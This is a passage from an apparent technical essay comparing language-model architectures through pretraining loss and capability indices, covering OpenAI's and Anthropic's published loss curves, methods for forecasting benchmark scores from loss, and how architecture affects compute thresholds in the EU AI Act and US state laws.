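| *Every Attention Matters* | Linear attention with fixed decay | Converted | No very long retrieval test |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Sliding windows | Converted | Worse at 128,000 tokens |

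The two hybrids trained from scratch did better than their baselines on long texts, and the converted one with sliding windows did worse. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of conversion from the effect of the layer type. The baselines also differ, since MiniMax's used full attention in every layer and was harder to beat than Olmo 3, which mostly uses sliding windows. Moonshot's hybrid still did better than an equally hard baseline, which is the strongest sign that a well-designed hybrid can keep long-range retrieval.

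MiniMax's report of multi-hop reasoning deficits is harder to reconcile with the others. Its hybrid used Lightning Attention, and newer designs that can erase and replace stored items may not have the same weakness. But the deficits appeared only at a larger scale, after tests on small models showed none. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and Kimi Linear has 3 billion active ones, so their success doesn't rule out similar deficits in a much larger model.

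Company reports alone can't settle this question. A developer usually trains only one large model of each kind, so outsiders can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs. The developer also chooses which test results to publish, usually after committing to one of the designs. Han and colleagues published loss curves for one set of models and task scores for another, and MiniMax published scores without losses. The smaller studies by Bae and colleagues and by Qiao and colleagues report both for the same models, and in both, the losses were close but the retrieval scores were not.

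## The loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

The developers of the most capable closed models publish many benchmark scores but rarely their losses. On November 22, 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released losses for 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of the 2020 study that compared LSTMs with Transformers, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve.

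### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own source code. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff explaining that they use this code because it has never been public, so the models are unlikely to have memorized it. The staff joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

Raschka (2026) confirms in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart is the ordinary loss $L$ in nats per token. The last column of the table is the typical probability of the correct token, $e^{-L}$.

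| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Pachocki argues that better prediction underlies most gains in capability. In his view, most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI use the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also thinks loss stays useful for longer than benchmarks, which new models quickly saturate, so he wants developers to base shared limits partly on loss.

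KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) summarizes Pachocki's evidence, a list of abilities that appeared as the loss fell. Fluent conversation appeared at about 0.99 and useful chain of thought at about 0.91. Large gains in computer security and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving long-open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

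This is weak evidence that loss determines capability. Later models also had more post-training, so their new abilities may not come from better prediction alone. The list was drawn up in hindsight, too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

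Pachocki acknowledges several limitations, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the entropy of OpenAI's code, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have, is 0.5 nats per token, the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 35% of the avoidable loss. If the entropy is 0.7, it removed 70%. Drops of the same size along the curve may therefore represent very different amounts of improvement.

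### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of both charts, gives the individual values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 a year later. Three successive Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. The loss then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026.

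These numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Claude predicts text three times as well. Each company tests on its own code, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that each also uses its own units. A token of code usually covers several characters, so reporting loss per token in one case and per character or byte in the other could produce a difference of about this size.

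oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even a slope depends on the units, however, so a proportional change is safer. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, over roughly the same period. The companies' predictors may have improved at a similar rate, though the two test texts could have different entropies.

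### The capability index

To compare loss with capability, Kaplan uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI developed the index with researchers from Google DeepMind, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The index solves the problem that each benchmark is useful for only a short time, because models improve quickly and a benchmark is informative only about models that do neither very badly nor almost perfectly on it.

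The method assumes that one number describes each model's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. An S-shaped curve connects these numbers to the score. In its simplest form, for a benchmark where guessing scores zero, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

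where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is its slope. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from existing scores for about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. Two models can therefore receive comparable capability numbers without having taken the same tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an index of 127 would score 21%, one with 137 would score 43%, and one with 149 would score 71%. Adding the same constant to every model's index and every benchmark's difficulty wouldn't change these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Differences in the index are meaningful, but a model with an index of 150 isn't 20% more capable than one with 125.

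Like loss, the index is an average, so two models could have the same index even if one was much worse at retrieval, especially if few of the benchmarks tested it. Ho and colleagues also warn that developers can optimize models for specific benchmarks, and that scores depend on how evaluators run the tests. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the publicly available ones, so comparing models from the same company is more reliable than comparing models across the two.

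### Similar losses and different scores

Several models from the same company have nearly the same loss but very different scores on the index.

| Model | Loss on the company's own scale | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

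The scores of GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points, although their losses differ by only 0.002 nats. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss alone therefore doesn't determine how capable a finished system is, or even which of two systems is better.

The likely reason is post-training. OpenAI trained o1 and o3, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The loss describes the model after pretraining, so it can't reflect this later training. It also measures how well the model predicts each token immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before answering. Of the two OpenAI models without this reasoning training, GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

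These cases provide very little evidence about architecture. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the designs of their models, and some systems may have equal losses because they share a base model. If o1 started from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, the two would have the same loss and the same architecture, and the entire 15.5-point difference would come from what was done after pretraining. The same could be true of the three Sonnet models.

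GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*), which hints that frontier architectures have changed. But OpenAI has not published results for a conventional model with the same loss and post-training. To learn about the effects of architecture from frontier models, we would need scores for the base models, or for different base models given the same post-training.

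Anthropic's recent models provide a less dramatic comparison. The figures again come from 机器之心's account of the charts.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

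Across these seven models, the correlation between loss and the index is −0.95. Models that one company builds within six months probably have fairly similar post-training, which may be why loss is so much more informative here than in the earlier cases. Both measures also improved over time, which contributes to the correlation.

Even this small group has exceptions. The unreleased August model has almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scores 3.6 points lower. It also scores slightly lower than Opus 5.5, which has a higher loss. The August model may have had less post-training, or the differences could partly reflect noise in the index.

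### Progress at a fixed loss

Open-weight models allow a more systematic estimate, because anyone can measure the loss of their base models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The analysis fits a straight-line relationship of the form

$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,L + c\,t$$

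where $L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient $c$ is then the yearly improvement among models with the same loss.

Ivanov estimates this improvement at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress would have happened without any reduction in loss. All 19 were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial benefit of teaching a model to reason, which may explain much of the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

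The 6.9 points cannot all be attributed to post-training. The coefficient on release date includes anything that changed over those 18 months and affected capability at a given loss, possibly including longer reasoning, different pretraining data and new architectures. Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in the index, but the models cover a very wide range of sizes. As with the straight line through 31 public models, a close overall fit can hide differences of a few points between similar models.

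Even the effects of different kinds of post-training are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, gave models more computation when answering and introduced written reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up around then on three of the analysis's four measures, but not on the fourth, which is based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. So post-training may improve some abilities much more than others, and two systems built from the same base model could have different strengths.

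Capabilities also began improving faster during a period when most of OpenAI's new models predicted text only slightly better than the old ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5.

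### Doubts about OpenAI's curve

The opposite happened in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 afterward, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's summary of the analysis, the index did not accelerate as much.

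Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Ord also objects to the choice of text. If newer models train on a larger share of code, their loss will fall faster on code than on other writing, and the curve will overstate their general improvement.

Ivanov's results somewhat weaken the second objection. They include losses on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the estimated improvement at a fixed loss hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. But Ivanov tested open-weight models, and OpenAI may have changed its own data mixture more abruptly.

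A change of tokenizer could distort an earlier part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. A larger vocabulary usually encodes the same text in fewer tokens, so the switch would have raised GPT-4o's loss per token.

If o200k needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05 nats instead of less than 0.01. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore hide real progress around 2024. It would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 if all three use the same tokenizer, and it can't explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

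OpenAI also admits that its test set is small, which matters most for small differences, such as the 0.002 nats between o1 and o3, and much less for the drop of 0.143 nats from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Because every model is tested on the same code, an unusually hard passage raises all the losses, and its effect partly cancels out in comparisons. A larger sample of the same code would reduce the remaining noise, but the losses would still measure how well the models predict one company's software.

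If the acceleration is real, the index may have lagged behind it because the improvement is concentrated in code, or because developers need time to build post-training that makes full use of better base models. The same drop in loss may also correspond to different gains in the index at different points on the curve, since neither scale's units guarantee a constant ratio.

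## Forecasting capabilities from loss when the architecture changes

Forecasters can predict a model's test score from its expected loss, using a curve fitted to earlier models. If those models were all Transformers and the next one is a hybrid or a fixed-state model, the curve may not apply to it. Developers can check for this before committing to a large training run, but only if they measure more than average loss.

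### The two steps

The first step is to fit loss as a function of training compute. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start from the usual formula, in which loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOP). If $M = D/N$ is the number of tokens per parameter, and parameters and tokens have the same exponent, the formula becomes

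$$L(C, M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains with unlimited compute, and $a$, $b$ and $\eta$ are fitted constants. For a fixed $M$, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss.

The second step is to fit the test score as a function of loss. For the average error rate over many tests, Gadre and colleagues use

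$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

with fitted constants $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$. For a single test, an S-shaped curve is more suitable, because weak models all score near chance and strong ones all score near the maximum. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a curve that we can write as

$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

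Here $b$ is roughly the score from guessing, $a$ is the difference between that and the best possible score, $k$ is the steepness of the curve, and $L_0$ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between the two. To forecast a score, one puts the planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

### The record on Transformers

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 Transformers with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.7%, using a three-hundredth of the compute used to train it. They also predicted the average error rate over 17 tests for three 6.9-billion-parameter models, one per dataset, and were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9% of the true value.

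Forecasts for individual tests were much worse, with errors of 2% to 82%. The second step took about 1,000 GPU-hours, compared with 100 for the first, because it required a 1.4-billion-parameter model. When Gadre and colleagues left that model out of the fit, the 0.05% error rose to 10.6%. The 17 tests were also favorable ones, chosen from a set of 46 because at least one small model scored 10 points above chance on each.

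Meta used a similar method before training its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company first used training runs of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. It then converted this loss to accuracy with a curve fitted to both those runs and the older Llama 2 models. The final model used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, almost 4,000 times as much as the largest of the small runs, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its accuracy. The second step worked in this case even though the Llama 2 models had a different data mixture and tokenizer, but all the models were standard dense Transformers.

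Bhagia and colleagues applied the method to eight tests separately. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two large models. In the table, "answer loss" means the forecast used the loss on the correct answers, and "general loss" means it used the loss on ordinary web text. The figures are errors in percentage points.

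| Test | Answer loss, 7B | Answer loss, 13B | General loss, 7B | General loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

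Predictions from answer loss were within about 2 points of the actual score on four tests, and their average error was about 4 points. Predictions from general loss had a lower average error because they were more accurate on the two ARC tests, but they were less accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU and HellaSwag have by far the most questions, so Bhagia and colleagues give them more weight and recommend answer loss for most new tasks.

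For these forecasts, the researchers scored each answer by its probability. When the models instead had to pick the letter of a listed choice, the small models only guessed, so the researchers had to fit the curve to early checkpoints of the large models. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models followed different curves. So even two Transformers trained on the same data mixture can need separate curves for the second step if the test format is demanding enough.

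More recent work questions whether the detour through loss is worthwhile. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with Transformers of up to 17 billion parameters. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they predicted accuracy directly from compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

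where $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted for each test. In their comparison, this formula had an average error of 2.0%, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss that the second step then amplifies. A broader evaluation that included mathematics and programming gave an error of 4.7% for the direct formula, so its advantage may be smaller on harder tasks.

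Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. Their one-step version, which combined both formulas into one with seven free constants, had average errors of more than 30 points. Apple's direct formula has only two constants, which probably makes it much more stable. It also doesn't depend on loss meaning the same thing in two architectures. But its constants are still fitted to one architecture and one training recipe, so anyone changing the design would have to refit them.

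The first step also has problems when the architecture changes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues could not reliably fit a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they could with 256. When they compared two placements of a Transformer's normalization layers, they predicted that the newer design would stay ahead at large scale if both designs had the same minimum loss, $E$, but that the older one would eventually overtake it if each had its own. Small models' losses are too far from the minimum to show which assumption is right.

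### What happens if the curve shifts

Suppose a forecaster has fitted this curve to Transformers on a test with four choices per question:

$$\text{Score} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{10(L - L_0)}}, \qquad L_0 = 2.2$$

A model with a new architecture is expected to reach a loss of 2.10, so the forecast is about 80%. But the new architecture is worse at something the test requires, and its curve has $L_0 = 2.1$. The model reaches the predicted loss but scores about 62%, because the 0.1-nat shift in the curve lowers its score by 17 points.

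| Loss | Forecast from the Transformer curve | Actual score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 28.6% | 26.3% | 2.2 |
| 2.40 | 33.9% | 28.6% | 5.4 |
| 2.20 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 17.3 |
| 2.10 | 79.8% | 62.5% | 17.3 |
| 1.90 | 96.4% | 91.1% | 5.4 |

The error is largest in the middle of the curve and small at both ends, which makes the shift hard to notice early. On a 1,000-question test, the difference between two scores near 27% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap at a loss of 2.50 would look like noise. A developer who tested only small models could conclude that the two architectures were equivalent.

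The shift can also reverse a decision. If a Transformer trained with the same compute would reach a loss of 2.15, its forecast score is 72%. The new model's lower loss makes it seem 8 points better, but it is 9 points worse. By comparison, a 0.7% error in the predicted loss, like the one Gadre and colleagues reported, would change the forecast at 2.10 by only about 2 points.

On short questions like those in HellaSwag and MMLU, the error from changing the architecture, for example from Llama to Mamba, should usually be much smaller than the 17 points in the example. The curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted to real tests are less steep than the example's. At its steepest, their HellaSwag curve rises by 2.3 points for each reduction of 0.01 bits per byte in answer loss, and their MMLU curve rises by 0.9 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that such changes in architecture shifted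 their loss-to-loss curves only very slightly.

Architectures can differ more on tests that depend on the prompt. MiniMax's sliding-window hybrid matched full attention on MMLU but scored 18 points lower on one long-text task. Accuracy also falls more steeply as loss rises when an answer has to be exactly right. Gadre and colleagues mention the simple case of a task that requires $\ell$ correct tokens in a row, where the chance of success is about $e^{-\ell L}$. If $L$ is the loss on the answer itself and the answer has ten tokens, an extra 0.1 nats per token reduces the success rate by almost two-thirds.

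### Errors with other causes

A forecast can be wrong for reasons unrelated to architecture. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ask why scores are much harder to predict than loss. One reason, according to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' summary, is that accuracy is computed from the model's probabilities through several transformations, each of which weakens the relationship with scale. For instance, the probability of the correct answer might rise from 20% to 30% while that of a wrong answer rises from 15% to 35%. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20 nats, but the model now gets the question wrong.

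As a remedy, Bhagia and colleagues tried including the wrong answers in the loss. When the actual value of this new measure was known, it predicted accuracy slightly better, with an average error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But it made the overall forecasts worse because its values fell in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, 0.69 nats corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. An error of 0.6% in predicting the measure became an error of 2.9% in the predicted accuracy. A good intermediate measure therefore has to be easy to predict as well as closely related to accuracy.

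*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tests from Gadre and colleagues' study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a trend, stayed flat, or jumped suddenly.

The 39% figure somewhat understates how well loss predicts capabilities. It counts sudden jumps as failures, although an S-shaped curve can describe them once some models are past the jump. Some irregularities came from the experimental setup. CommonsenseQA scores rose and then fell in one set of models but improved smoothly in another, and the two studies used different numbers of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. On CoQA, a test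 of conversational question answering, measuring loss on code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

Noise and irregular tasks can be distinguished from a shifted curve. Noise scatters models on both sides of the curve, and averaging over more questions or checkpoints reduces it. Bhagia and colleagues found that it can also be detected in advance, because errors in the second step were larger on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more near the end of training (a correlation of 0.82). An irregular task is irregular for Transformers too. If the architecture has shifted the curve, Transformers stay close to the original curve while models of the new design consistently fall on one side of it, and testing more Transformers doesn't help. All of these forecasts concern models straight from pretraining, and post-training can raise scores by more than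 any of the errors discussed here.

### Measures that could reveal a shift

Loss by position in the context takes the least extra work to measure, because evaluators already compute the loss on every token and only have to average early and late tokens separately. This measure revealed the weakness of LSTMs in 2020. But a good result is only weak evidence that a model can retrieve information from its context. In Meta's comparison, Mamba predicted long books well but was poor at finding distant numbers. Veličković and colleagues cite experiments in which models kept a low perplexity even when they had no access to the relevant information. Most late tokens are predictable from the few sentences before them, so an average over them can hide a retrieval problem just as the overall average does.

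Loss on copyable tokens, such as the second words of repeated rare pairs, is more specific. Measuring it requires one pass over ordinary text and a count of pairs in the training data, but no new test data. There is fairly good evidence that it reveals weaknesses that average loss misses. In the models that Arora and colleagues tested, it revealed RWKV's weak recall, which had hardly affected the average loss.

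The measure also seems to be related to performance on retrieval tasks. In Brösamle's experiments, the standard Transformer, LEMA and Gated DeltaNet ranked in the same order on distant repeated pairs as they did at finding a number in a long text. LEMA and Gated DeltaNet swapped places on nearby pairs, though, so a single average over all repeated pairs could have been misleading. Three designs are too few to fit a forecasting curve.

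LongPPL covers more than literal copying. Fang and colleagues proposed it in 2025 because, as Veličković and colleagues explain, the useful signal can vanish in an average over thousands of tokens. It keeps only a set $K$ of key tokens, those that distant text helps to predict:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K}\ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose key tokens make up 1% of a text, and a new architecture's loss is one nat higher on each of them. The average loss rises by 0.01 nats, which is less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds, but LongPPL rises by a factor of 2.7.

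An evaluator finds the key tokens by comparing predictions made with the full text and with only the recent part, so LongPPL takes more compute than a single pass but requires no training. In experiments by Qiao and colleagues, it distinguished hybrids whose validation losses were almost the same. The difference in LongPPL shrank with further training, so a poor score early in a run may exaggerate the final weakness. Veličković and colleagues add that perplexity still mixes confidence with correctness, even when it is averaged over fewer tokens.

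None of these measures gives a score directly. To get one, developers can train a few small models with the new architecture and refit the second step. This takes little extra compute if they are already training small models to predict the loss, because every checkpoint adds a point to the curve. Bhagia and colleagues got about 1,400 points from their 16 models. Lourie and colleagues' comparison of normalization layers, which included this check, used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

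Forecasts become less accurate if the small models are too small. When Bhagia and colleagues reduced their ladder from 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute to 0.1%, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. They also found that larger models improved the forecast more than longer training did. In the invented example, the shift would be almost undetectable at a loss of 2.50 but obvious at 2.20. None of these forecasting studies predicted the scores of a large hybrid or fixed-state model, so the benefit of refitting remains an inference from their results on Transformers.

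Using answer loss instead of general loss should also make the second step more robust to a new architecture. If a model can't find the answer in its prompt, it gives that answer a low probability, so its answer loss is high even if its general loss is low. The weakness then appears in the first step, which developers have to refit for the new design anyway. This works only if the test questions require the ability the model lacks, and short questions about science or common sense mostly don't require retrieving information from the prompt.

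Direct recall tests give the most convincing warning because they measure the ability itself. They require no training beyond that of the model under test, and evaluators can generate as many prompts as they want. The phone-book test revealed a large weakness in 8-billion-parameter Mamba models that scored as well as a Transformer on short questions. But easy versions can mislead. Brösamle shows that after the filler sentence has repeated a few times, further repetitions don't change LEMA's memory, so success on a very long text of this kind is weak evidence of its capacity.

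Hard versions have the opposite problem, since small models may fail all of them. On most of RULER's other retrieval tasks, Brösamle's LEMA and Gated DeltaNet models rarely produced the answer. Their loss on the correct answer still differed, and Gated DeltaNet's was mostly lower on short texts and LEMA's on long ones. Evaluators can use this loss to compare small models that would all score near zero on accuracy.

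Training tiny models on recall alone takes even less compute, but the results may not carry over to language models. Two-layer LEMA models trained on lists of 8 pairs recalled values almost perfectly from lists of 4,096. But when Brösamle trained LEMA on ordinary text, it was clearly worse than a standard Transformer at long-range recall.

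## Compute thresholds and limits based on loss

Governments that regulate advanced AI have to decide which models need extra oversight, preferably before training ends. Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies also set limits based on loss. Both approaches work best if the same compute or loss corresponds to roughly the same capabilities in every architecture.

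### From compute to risk

A compute threshold relies on three relationships: more training compute usually lowers loss, lower loss usually brings greater capability, and greater capability usually brings greater risk. Architecture can weaken the first relationship because an efficient design reaches the same loss with less compute. It can weaken the second because models with the same loss can have different abilities.

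Suppose a rule applies above $10^{26}$ FLOP because regulators are worried about what a standard Transformer can do at the loss it reaches there. A design three times as efficient reaches that loss at about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well below the threshold. Its developer could also continue to just under $10^{26}$ FLOP and end up with a better predictor than any Transformer the rule exempts. If avoidable loss is proportional to $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is compute, this model would have

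$$1 - 3^{-0.15} \approx 15\%$$

less avoidable loss than a Transformer at the threshold.

Regulators could divide the threshold by three, but that would correct only for the difference in compute needed to reach a given loss. If the new design were a fixed-state model with poor retrieval, the lower threshold would cover some models less capable than Transformers with the same loss. If it were a looped model that reasons unusually well for its loss, the lower threshold would still exempt some models more capable than the Transformers it covers.

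The third link, from capability to danger, is also loose because the danger depends on a model's safeguards and on who uses it. Architecture matters less here, except where it affects how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning.

### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law treats such a model as a systemic risk and requires its provider to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

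A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is an exception to the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its benchmark results, size, training data or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Act lists algorithmic improvements, which would include more efficient architectures, among the reasons for doing so.

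California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it places additional duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses $10^{26}$ operations. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

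California's threshold is harder to revise than the European one. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The governor's office has already announced further steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

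The $10^{26}$ threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Mowshowitz quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI companies more recently agreed under the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices.

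### What counts as training compute

These laws count computation beyond pretraining. California's definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to an existing model. The EU's count also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let providers estimate the total from hardware use or the model's architecture, with an error of up to 30%, which is small compared with a threefold gain in efficiency.

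Architecture also affects how training compute is estimated. The usual estimate is $6ND$ FLOP for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, but for a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ must include only the active parameters. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so by this formula its pretraining would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and $10^{26}$ at about 160 trillion. Using its 2.8 trillion total parameters instead would overstate the compute by a factor of 27.

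For a looped model, by contrast, counting each stored parameter once understates compute. Nvidia's four-loop design stores 52 layers but computes 124 for each token, so the estimate would be too low by more than half. These errors are easy to fix by counting the operations themselves, but even a correct count doesn't measure how much a model learned from each operation.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

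The proportion of compute that a new architecture saves can grow as the target loss falls, so correcting for it once may not be enough for regulators. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve with training compute, subtracting an estimated unavoidable loss of 1.9 from each result. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

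The ratio grows because the two architectures improve at different rates. If the avoidable loss of architecture $i$ is $a_i C^{-\alpha_i}$, it needs $(a_i/\ell)^{1/\alpha_i}$ FLOP to reach an avoidable loss of $\ell$. The ratio of the old design's compute to the new one's is therefore
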